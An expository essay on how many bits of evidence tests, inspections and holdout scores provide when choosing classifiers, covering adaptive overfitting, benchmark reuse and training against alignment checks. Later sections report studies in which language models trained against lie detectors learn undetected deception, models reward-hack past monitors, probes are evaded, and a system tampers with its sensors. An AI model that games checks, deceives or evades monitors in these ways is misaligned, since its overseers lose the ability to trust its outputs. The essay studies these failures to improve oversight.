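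Stating the nine directions takes 9 bits. Models forced to follow the opposite directions did significantly worse at every sample size, so the directions were correct. But with data from a few hundred patients, they no longer improved accuracy on similar patients. The constrained and unconstrained models still made different predictions, even in the largest samples. The test patients were a random fifth of the same records, so it is unknown whether the constrained model would perform better at a new hospital.

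A second experiment tested whether clinicians could recognize the constrained model. Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, for a total of 216. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one per model, showing the five features that most affected the prediction and how much each raised or lowered it. They chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

Clinicians picked the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Even at the top of that interval, a judgment would provide only 0.005 bits about which model followed the rule, although clinicians could state the rule in a survey. The charts may partly explain this, because a chart for one patient does not show what the model would predict if the same patient had a more advanced tumour, and that is where the models break the rule.

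Vallon and colleagues instead emphasize that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two charts differed more (p = 0.031), and take this as first evidence that such feedback could work. But if the average is at chance and the rate rises with the difference, clinicians probably tended to choose the unconstrained model when the charts were similar. A developer who used all 216 judgments to choose a model would have gained nothing from them.

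### Judging many claims at once

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a more ambitious use of human priors, now called imitative generalization. Suppose every husky in the labelled dog photographs is on snow, but some huskies in the deployment photographs are on grass. A network may learn that a white lower half of the image means "husky". People would find that rule absurd even if they had never seen a husky, and Christiano's aim is to make their judgment part of the training objective.

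The method searches for a set of background claims, z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", along with similar claims about other breeds. People judge how plausible z is and how likely each training label yᵢ would be for its picture xᵢ if z were true. Models learn to imitate both judgments, so that a program can search through many possible sets of claims for the one that maximizes

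log₂ P(z) + Σ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

People then use the highest-scoring z to label deployment photographs, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. The formula is the two-part code length with its sign reversed. The length of a hypothesis is −log₂ of the probability people give it, so human judgment sets the length that a programming language would otherwise set. The snow rule and the wolf-like-dog rule fit the training labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on the first term, the human prior.

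Critics object that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to assign one to a large conjunction of claims about the world. If z contains 1,000 independent claims, it takes 152 bits to encode when each claim is 90% likely and 74 bits when each is 95% likely. Few people can reliably tell 90% from 95%, but the difference here is 78 bits, far more than the 3 bits needed to choose from our pool. Real claims also depend on one another in complicated ways, so we cannot simply add up their bits.

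Defenders reply that people need only compare two versions of z and say which is more plausible, with help from AI if necessary. If people come to trust a network's prior more than their own, they can adopt it. Comparison removes much of the difficulty when the versions differ in one claim, because the other 999 claims add the same number of bits to both and cancel out. The remaining question might be how much likelier "husky" is to refer to the dog than to the snow. But the answer may depend on the other 999 claims, and people would then have to keep all of them in mind to judge one.

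## Subtracting the bits that were fitted to noise

After using inspection, checks and prior knowledge to choose a classifier, a developer will usually want to measure its accuracy on labelled examples from deployment. If the developer also uses those measurements to choose the classifier, part of the choice will reflect luck in those particular examples. The bits fitted to luck don't improve accuracy on new inputs, so the developer has to subtract them.

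### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose all 64 candidates have a true accuracy of exactly 90% and make unrelated errors, and the developer scores them on the same 1,000 photographs. Their scores will spread around 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and the highest will average about 92.2%. Picking the top scorer takes 6 bits of selection but doesn't improve accuracy, since it will get 90% of new photographs right, like all the others. Its score is therefore about 2.2 points too high on average. Russo and Zou's inequality limits this average bias to at most 4.6 points here.

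The winning score can overstate the classifier's accuracy even when the developer has picked well. In the cow and camel pool, the top scorer on 20 random photographs is nearly always a good candidate. But about 65% of the time at least one of the 8 good candidates gets all 20 right, and the developer then sees a score of 100% for a classifier that is 90% accurate.

Scoring the winner again on fresh photographs removes the bias. A developer who has no more labels needs to know how much to subtract.

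### The margin for N candidates

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the number of labels needed to find the best candidate, also gives the amount to subtract. For N candidates fixed before anyone looks at the n evaluation examples, the probability that any score is more than t too high is at most N exp(−2nt²). If δ is the acceptable chance of being misled, the margin is therefore

t = √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

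With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's score is more than t too high, so the winner's score isn't either. The table uses n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Candidates compared on the evaluation data | Bits chosen by score | Margin to subtract (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One, picked by inspection | 0 | 3.9 |
| The 8 that passed inspection | 3 | 5.0 |
| All 64 | 6 | 6.0 |
| A million | 20 | 9.2 |

Choosing among all 64 candidates by score adds 2.1 points to the margin, which is small compared with the 26 points that a good candidate gains over a random one. The number of labels affects the margin more. With 100 labeled examples, the margin is 12 points for one candidate and 19 for 64.

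An inspector who narrows the pool from 64 to 8 without seeing the evaluation data adds 3 bits that require no correction, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any candidate picked independently of that data, however the inspector picked it. If the inspector has seen the scores, the top scorer's heat map may look more convincing, so the developer should treat the inspector's verdict as part of a choice among all 64 and subtract 6.0 points.

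The 6.0-point margin holds for all 64 candidates at once, so it applies however the person chooses among them and however often they look at the scores. It accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the evaluation examples and the deployment distribution.

### Trying again after seeing the results

The bits are harder to count when the person can make new classifiers in response to the scores. Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, calls the result "manual overfitting" and illustrates it with Thomas, a physicist who now works for a bank.

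Thomas has to predict from 1,000 economic indicators whether the yen-dollar exchange rate will rise the next day. His program searches a large class of rules, each combining four thresholds on the indicators, and finds one that is right on all 500 days in the database. A theorem similar to the bound above, where N is the number of rules in the class, gives him a guarantee that the rule will keep working. His boss demands a better guarantee, so Thomas tries other classes. Most contain no good rule, but eventually he finds a smaller class that contains one, and the smaller N gives a stronger guarantee. Then he notices that the new rule is almost identical to the old one. He could have gotten the same improvement by deleting 90% of the first class while keeping the good rule.

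The theorem requires Thomas to fix the class before he looks at the data. By changing it afterwards, he did part of the learning algorithm's work by hand, so the true N is much larger than the size of the class he reports. If he had listed 1,000 classes of equal size in advance and found a good rule in the 45th, N would be at most 1,000 times the size of one class, which adds at most about 10 bits. But Thomas thinks up each class after seeing how the last one failed, so he has no fixed list of classes to count.

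Burfoot argues that a separate test set doesn't prevent overfitting if the developer measures every attempt on it and keeps the best. A research field can do the same thing when researchers try many algorithms and publish only the one with a good test score.

He also retells the story in terms of data compression. Thomas must send the exchange rates to a colleague in Madagascar who already has the indicators, and the two agree on a code before the colleague leaves. Once Thomas has seen the data, he can easily devise a shorter code, but the colleague can't read it unless Thomas sends the new code too, which defeats the purpose. Any change made after seeing the data takes some number of bits to describe, and the total should include those bits.

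### Counting the feedback

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, avoid the need for a list by counting the bits a person learns from the evaluation data. If the person has received k bits of feedback, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers. A person with fixed habits would choose one next classifier after each sequence, so the feedback can lead to at most 2^k classifiers. If each has a probability of at most β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the chosen classifier has a misleading score is at most 2^k × β. In the formula for the margin, 2^k replaces N.

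An exact score on 1,000 photographs can take 1,001 values, so it gives the developer up to about 10 bits. A developer who designs an eleventh classifier after seeing ten exact scores has received up to 100 bits, and the margin is 19 points. If the developer had heard only "better" or "not better" each time, the margin would be 7.0 points. For ten classifiers designed in advance, it is 5.1 points.

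These are worst cases, but a simple routine can come close to them. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 variables of pure noise, labels set by coin toss, and training and holdout sets of 10,000 examples each. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then classified by majority vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can beat 50% on new data. Each variable had matched the holdout labels slightly better than chance by luck, and the vote combined these 500 small advantages. For 10,000 classifiers fixed in advance, the margin on that holdout set would have been only 2.5 points.

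The bits in this argument count possible answers, and bits of mutual information can't replace them. Suppose a classifier fixed in advance has a one in a million chance of getting a misleading score. One bit of feedback raises that chance to at most two in a million. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, one bit of mutual information could raise it to 2.5%, because mutual information is an average and can be small even when a rare leak is very large.

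### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout set and limits what the analyst learns. The analyst can use the training set freely. To check a classifier, the analyst submits it, and Thresholdout follows these steps:

1. It calculates the classifier's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores are close.
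3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single holdout example has much effect on the answers. This property, differential privacy, originally protected people's records in a database. Here it prevents the analyst from fitting a classifier to individual examples. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

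In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. Reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points, the size of the threshold. The researchers also used less noise than their proof requires.

A related program, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and limits the number of times it reports a failure. If 1,000 checks produce at most 5 failures, recording which checks failed takes about 43 bits instead of 1,000. An analyst who seldom overfits therefore uses up very little of the holdout set.

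### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Real benchmarks seldom have this kind of protection. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, and nobody recorded the feedback that researchers received from it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) therefore estimates overfitting from the number of bits needed to describe the finished classifier.

If k bits can describe a classifier, it is one of at most 2^k, and the margin follows as before. But a modern network has millions of parameters, and a description that lists them gives a margin above 100%. Arora and Zhang observe that researchers never communicate the parameters, only the training method, and a referee who follows that method with different random starting weights gets a network that performs about as well. So the description only has to be long enough for the referee to reproduce the result.

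The length of a classifier's description depends on what the referee reading it already knows, so Arora and Zhang specify an "informed but unbiased" referee. This referee knows everything that anyone knew when the test set was created and nothing discovered since, like Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years in Washington Irving's story. Older knowledge adds no bits because the test set can't have influenced it. The description can simply say "Train with momentum 0.9", for example, because momentum was a standard technique before ImageNet. Researchers invented batch normalization later and may have adopted it partly because it raised scores on this test set, so the description has to spell out its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

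Their theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier with a description of at most C bits:

true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (k + log₂(C/δ)) / n)

Here k is the length of the classifier's description and n is the number of test images. Because p is the bound itself, we find it by trying values until both sides are equal. The factor p(1 − p) makes the margin smaller for accurate classifiers, whose scores vary less by chance. The term log₂(C/δ) accounts for not fixing the length in advance.

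ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, omits the right label from its five best guesses on 4.49% of 50,000 ImageNet images. Arora and Zhang describe it in 426 bits. With C = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on its true error is 7.39%.

The count depends on two debatable choices. The first is how many bits to assign to English text. Arora and Zhang try 1 bit per character, based on how predictable written English is, and 10 bits per word, based on a simplified English with 875 approved words. The second is whether to assume the referee already knows the methods of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its designers developed it on the 2010 data, so its methods may count as older knowledge.

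| Cost of English | Referee knows AlexNet's methods | Description length | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character | yes | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| 10 bits per word | yes | 556 bits | 7.89% |
| 1 bit per character | no | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| 10 bits per word | no | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |

The longest description is 2.4 times as long as the shortest, but the margin rises only from 2.9 to 5.0 points because it grows with the square root of the length. One weakness is that Arora and Zhang wrote the descriptions themselves, and no referee whose knowledge stopped at 2012 was available to confirm that the descriptions suffice.

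### AI agents as referees

Researchers can test short descriptions directly with AI agents, because an agent can start each task with no memory of the last one. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), one agent searched for good training methods on eight datasets, guided by scores on validation data. A second agent summarized the method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent received only the summary and the training data.

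The third agent came within 5% of the first agent's score at 38 of the 41 points where the first had set a new record. Without a summary, it reached only the level of the first agent's first attempt, so the 32 tokens did carry useful information. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. If the agent can choose from 100,000 tokens, 32 of them can carry more than 500 bits, which makes the margin on 5,000 validation examples about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues note that real summaries use only a small part of the possible combinations. An agent is informed but can't be relied on to be unbiased, since its training may have included research influenced by the validation data, or even the data themselves.

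In another experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new classifier beat the best one so far. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard based on this idea, the Ladder, in 2015. The first attempt is automatically a record, so 50 attempts with seven records have about 14 million possible histories, or 24 bits. The margin on 5,000 examples grows from 2.4 points at the first record to 4.7 at the seventh. Agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on new data as agents that saw exact scores, so a developer could withhold exact scores from such agents without losing accuracy.

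Bertran and colleagues then gave agents full access to the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, validation performance was more than 10% better than performance on new data. A fresh agent given a 128-token summary could not reproduce the validation result at any of these 38 checkpoints, and it also failed at 6 of the other 64. So if a score can't be reproduced from a short description, that is a good sign of overfitting, at least when the overfitting is this blatant.

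### Test sets after years of reuse

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether years of reuse had made famous test sets misleading. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

Three things could cause such a drop: overfitting to the old test set, luck in sampling the new one, or a difference between the old and new images. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, luck accounts for about 1 point of the drop at most. If overfitting were the cause, later classifiers should have lost more, since their designers had more years of scores to learn from, but they lost slightly less. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best classifier from 82.9% to 72.2%. A method older than deep networks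 also lost 11 points. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the classifiers hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had gathered. This bears on developers' priorities, because a small, unintended change in how people selected photographs lowered accuracy more than a decade of overfitting did.

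Competitions on the website Kaggle offer a cleaner test. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the organizers rank them at the end on another part, which is no harder because it comes from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred such competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, a result that Bertran and colleagues and Arora and Zhang both cite.

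Similarity among classifiers is one explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar classifiers together, so picking the higher-scoring of two adds little bias. Even without this effect, an exact version of the calculation for N fixed candidates allows about 257,000 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the chance that any score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5%. Similarity raises that number about fourfold. In the extreme version of the cow and camel pool, where all the good candidates are identical and so are all the bad ones, N is effectively 2, and the margin on 1,000 examples is 4.3 points instead of 6.0.

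Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the bias directly by tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 networks of 40 kinds. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and picked the best one twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing one of 30 combinations is up to 4.9 bits of selection. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks with small test sets. For 35 of the 40 kinds, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

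Only two pairs of neighbours swapped places in the rankings when every network had this advantage, but 18 of the 40 networks overtook a competitor when each had it alone. Subtracting the margin therefore matters most when candidates have had unequal chances to fit the evaluation data, such as when a developer spends weeks tuning a favourite on those data and compares it with a rival scored once. Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier scores, so their results may understate the bias from a person who does.

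### Leaderboards with more than one winner

The reassuring studies mostly concern tests with a single ranking, but language-model leaderboards often report separate scores for many tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that separate scores can make a test set much less reusable. With one ranking, developers who respond only to new records receive little feedback, and the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. If users can weight the tasks however they like, many more submissions are the best under some weighting, and each reveals something. In the worst case, the test set then has to grow with √k, and the number of tasks needed for this grows only with log k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

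Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real leaderboards. They submitted thousands of programs, each of which picked one of two language models at random to answer each question. They then combined the programs that had done well into a final program by majority vote. None of the final programs was the best on held-out questions.

| Feedback to the attacker | False winners | Gap between leaderboard and held-out scores (90th percentile) |
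|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 48.5% | 4.1 points |
| Task scores of every program that no earlier one matched or beat on all tasks | 95.2% | 8.4 points |

Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development, where few people submit 32,768 random programs. But a developer who reuses stress tests and looks at each score separately gets the richer kind of feedback.

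When test questions are public, a model can simply be trained on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports on small models trained on the test items of HELM Lite, a collection of ten language tasks. One of them outscored the best model on the leaderboard in nine of the ten tasks, with 99.9% against 75.7% on legal questions, for example. No margin helps here, because the model's description would have to include the answers.

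### Seeds and claims of superiority

Claims that one training method is better than another can also reflect luck in the random seed. Researchers often compare one classifier trained with each method, but either method might have done better or worse with another seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds this variation to an earlier estimate of how often such claims in medical imaging are false. Even counting only luck in the test set, the earlier estimate put the chance of a wrong ranking above 5% for 86% of classification papers.

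If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. More test images do not reduce this variation, so even with an unlimited number, the observed difference would have to exceed 2.3 points to bring the chance of a false claim below 5%. In simulations with realistic test sets, Sanchez and colleagues found that the difference had to exceed 3 points. With fewer than 300 test images, even a 6-point difference in classification accuracy was not enough.

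The 1-point figure may be too high for larger datasets. It comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, and Jordan's analysis of CIFAR-10 networks showed that most of the measured variation between seeds can be due to chance in which examples the test set contains. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge they may overestimate false claims for large test sets, though they expect seeds to matter more for particular groups of patients.

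Seed variation is noise when someone claims that a method of training or inspection will help again next time. Testing the method on one pool is not enough to support that claim, so they need to repeat the test with new seeds. With a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging ten seeds for each method would lower the minimum convincing difference from 2.3 points to about 0.7. A developer who only wants the better of two finished classifiers doesn't need to treat seed variation as noise, because those are the classifiers that will go into use.

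## When candidates are trained to pass the inspection

When a developer chooses a classifier by discarding candidates that fail the inspection, each extra bit doubles the number of candidates to train. Training every candidate until it passes would take less compute. But the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often bad candidates pass, and this training can make them pass more often. A pass may then be weaker evidence, just as a score is weaker evidence once a developer has tuned a classifier on the evaluation data.

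### One test, two uses

A thought experiment from 2025 shows how the two approaches differ. A developer wants an aligned AI model, one that does what its developers intend, and has a long list of training ideas, of which one in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to evade, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is a nearly identical misaligned model that passes.

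Suppose the developer tries ideas at random, discards each model that fails and keeps the first that passes. A pass multiplies the odds of alignment by 9, which is 3.2 bits of evidence. If the odds were 1 to 9 before the inspection, they are now even, so the model has a 50% probability of being aligned. The developer needs 5.6 attempts on average to find a model that passes.

Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training changes a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the penalty, and here a tiny change is enough. If all the misaligned models then pass, a pass is as common among them as among aligned ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass provides 0 bits of evidence and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is only a likely outcome, because nobody can be sure how training will change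 the models.

The same thing could happen to the cow and camel candidates. A pass from the 80/20 inspector provides 2 bits of evidence and raises expected accuracy from 63.75% to 70.9%. But if the developer adjusts every candidate until it passes, and the bad ones still rely on the background, expected accuracy stays at 63.75%.

Discarding candidates that fail is safer than training them to pass, because it can only select from what the training procedure already produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about picking the best of n outputs from a language model. It adds that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how common the exploit is and how many outputs are drawn. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is bad but looks better than any good one. A developer who keeps the most convincing of 64 candidates will pick a bad one 0.6% of the time,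 but with 60,000 candidates this rises to 99.8%. Accepting the first candidate that reaches a fixed standard avoids this problem.

### Where resampling falls short

Resampling does little if good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass provides 1 of the 6.6 bits needed and raises the chance of alignment to 2%. Several independent tests could provide the rest, but the developer would have to train many more models to find one that passes them all.

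Another objection is that attempts may succeed or fail together. The 50% figure assumes that each idea has its own independent 10% chance of working. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel and the chance returns to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is 1.2%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get one, but over all possible outcomes it is aligned only 10% of the time. Resampling helps only when the pool contains both good and bad candidates, so a developer should count failures as evidence about the pool.

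Developers also use validation scores to decide what to try next, which is a step towards training on the test. Dwork and colleagues' argument about feedback implies that each bit a developer learns can at most double the chance of a misleading pass. If that chance starts at 10%, four yes-or-no verdicts could, in the worst case, make the test worthless. The small amount of overfitting on public test sets suggests that ordinary searches come nowhere near this worst case.

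### When training on the test could pay

A published reply accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that developers should always keep a good test out of training. In logarithms,

log₂(odds after a pass) = log₂(odds before) + bits of evidence in a pass.

Training on the test can change both terms on the right. It may make a pass weaker evidence that a model is good and still be worthwhile if it makes good models sufficiently more common.

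In the thought experiment, 81 of every 100 models trained without the penalty are misaligned and fail the test. Suppose the penalty makes a share c of these aligned and teaches the rest only to pass. The share of aligned models is then 10% + 81% × c. When c is 49%, this reaches 50%, the same share that resampling gives. So training on the test beats resampling only if it aligns about half the models that would have failed. That is implausible for a test with a near-identical way around it. It is more plausible for the pasted-cow check if the developer uses thousands of animals and many backgrounds, because recognizing the animal may then be the easiest way to pass.

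The reply also points out that a developer limited to five attempts has a 37% chance that none passes, and may then have to use a model that failed. Timing also matters, because a test may be hard to evade early in training, when the model is weak, and easy later. Some tests are harmful to train on at any time. If a test counts the mistakes a model admits to, an honest model with small faults will do worse than a dishonest one that admits nothing, so a pass is evidence against honesty.

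The case for resampling is thus strongest when a test is easy to evade and the developer has the resources to discard models. The reply shows that training on a test can work better, but its cases are hypothetical. Experiments are needed to find out how often training fixes a fault instead of hiding it.

### Training against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with a detector that reads a model's internal activations and flags probable lies. Their dataset contains about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. The labelling scheme gave a truthful answer 1 point, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. The scheme imitated human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it.

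Before training, an unflagged answer is evidence of honesty. The table converts the detector's error rates into bits for three of the trained models. One training method rewarded answers the model generated itself, and the other used only the fixed pairs in the dataset.

| Lies the detector catches | Training method | Bits in an unflagged answer before training | Deceptive answers after training |
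|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | own answers | 1.2 | 93% |
| 95% | own answers | about 4 | 8% |
| 82% | fixed pairs | about 2.5 | 15% |

The original dataset has equal numbers of truthful and deceptive answers, so in the first row, an unflagged answer from it would be truthful 70% of the time. After training, only 7% of the model's answers were truthful, and nearly all its lies went unflagged. This is worse than in the thought experiment, where training left the share of good models unchanged, because undetected lies earned more points than truthful answers.

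Against a detector that catches 57% of lies, lying indiscriminately would earn 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 = 0.29 points per lie on average, less than the 1 point for the truth. The trained model must therefore have shifted towards the lies that this detector misses. Training on fixed pairs gives a model much less information about which of its own lies would pass, and in these experiments it kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting away from the original, honest model brought deception close to zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

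Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the detection rate at which training switches between producing honesty and producing evasion may be different for other datasets or larger models.

### Errors with a pattern

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. They penalized answers that a monitor flagged, using either another language model as a judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads activations). With either monitor, most of the ten training runs still ended in reward hacking.

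They then simulated monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Training cannot exploit random errors, because no kind of cheating passes more often than another. Against the 90% monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern that training can find. A monitor's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its value once training begins. Four judges that did about equally well before training lost different amounts of accuracy during it, and more capable judges tended to lose less.

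Adding a second judge may not help much either. In three runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Different judges evidently share weaknesses, so passing several of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

A developer can use a monitor more gently by screening, which means leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalizing them. This resembles resampling, except that the model keeps learning from the answers that pass. Suppose that 10% of answers are good, that the monitor passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and that it always gives the same verdict on the same kind of answer. After one round of screening, half the remaining answers are good. If the next version of the model copies those answers exactly, half its output will be good and all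 of it will pass, so screening again adds no evidence. Any reward for cheating then reinforces the bad answers that the monitor cannot detect.

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of the same programming task, compared penalties with screening over three runs each. With no intervention, the model cheated on 79% of problems. With a perfect monitor, it cheated on about 0% after training with penalties and 0.9% after training with screening. With less accurate monitors, penalties reduced cheating more than screening did but also harmed the model's programming more.

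Wong and colleagues found that screening kept a probe's readings from drifting as the model trained, but it did not stop cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with a judge did not help. They got better results on two other tasks by combining several changes, such as stronger judges and easier training problems, but no method eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

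### Keeping the detector up to date

A detector can also become outdated even when nobody trains against it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal representations can drift during ordinary reinforcement learning until a deception probe no longer recognizes them. Penalizing detected deception did not encourage this drift in their experiments, but it did encourage deceptive text that passed the probe. Wong and colleagues report instead that a penalty alone is enough to encourage drift. Either way, a developer who measures a detector's error rates before training needs to measure them again afterwards.

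*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested refitting the probe after every training step. With a fixed probe for harmful answers, the models soon satisfied the probe completely but kept giving harmful answers. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, a model's score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. People supplied no new labels for the refitting, so the improvement came from applying the original labelled examples to the model as it changed.

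The refitted probe still did not fully describe good behaviour. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused a harmful request outright, and many of their answers were garbled. Garbled answers pass a harm detector but are of little use. The honesty experiment did not have this problem.

New probes fitted after training still separated honest from dishonest examples almost perfectly, so training on one probe had not hidden the property from others. But the main check used prepared examples, which may be easier to classify than any lies the trained model still tells. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the reward-hacking study, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that such methods deserve research, though he does not know whether using them on the most advanced models would do more good than harm. For now, a developer who trains on some detectors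 should keep at least one very different detector out of training, because passing a detector used in training may provide no evidence.

### Looking right and being right

A test that measures appearance is limited even if nobody trains candidates to pass it. One online discussion illustrated this with proposals for aligning AI, each written as a text of 10,000 bits. Suppose that 2^200 of the 2^10,000 possible texts look promising to a reviewer and that 2^100 of those are correct. Requiring a text to look promising then provides 9,800 bits of selection, but picking out a correct text from the promising ones takes another 100 bits. Choosing the most promising-looking text will not provide those bits unless correct texts look better than incorrect ones.

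The numbers are invented, and critics object that, by the same count, almost every convincing proposal written by a person would be wrong too, however clever its author. But people don't draw at random from all convincing texts. Someone trying to find the truth reaches only a small part of that space, where correct texts are much more common. The missing bits then come from the process that produced the text. For classifiers, likewise, q depends on the training procedure and can be much higher than the share of good classifiers among all those that would pass.

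Better inspection can also supply some of the missing bits. In the same discussion, a participant guessed that 2^250 texts would still look promising after an expert had studied them for a day, but only 2^150 after five years. The longer study would supply 100 of the missing bits, leaving 50. It helps because the expert examines things that a quick reading misses. Asking for a more impressive first impression would not help. For example, if every candidate's heat map highlights the animal, a developer gains nothing by choosing the candidate with the clearest one.

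### Can an inspector always find the difference?

More study helps only if someone can find a difference. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether two very different processes could produce the same result with no practical way to tell which one produced it. Its example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a smaller number a and divide aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a.

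A few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so if a random number in that range passes for every a, the odds that it is prime rise about 21,000-fold, or 14.4 bits. But if we search for a multiple of 3 above 3 that passes, the first one we find is 561, and none of the later ones is prime either. Passing is nearly conclusive evidence that a random number is prime, but it is no evidence at all if we chose the number to meet a further requirement that primes cannot satisfy.

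The counterpart in AI is a system that searches for actions that will lead the sensors to show a good outcome. It may find actions that tamper with the sensors, particularly if tampering is easier than achieving the outcome. ARC hopes a difference in mechanism will always be detectable inside the model that makes the predictions.

A better test exists for primes. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 is not prime. ARC knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but the essay gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim that they can always be told apart is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim is so sweeping that the lack of a counterexample is weak support for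 it. A good test may also exist without anyone being able to find it. People knew the Fermat test long before the stronger tests of the 1970s, and nothing in the Fermat test suggests them.

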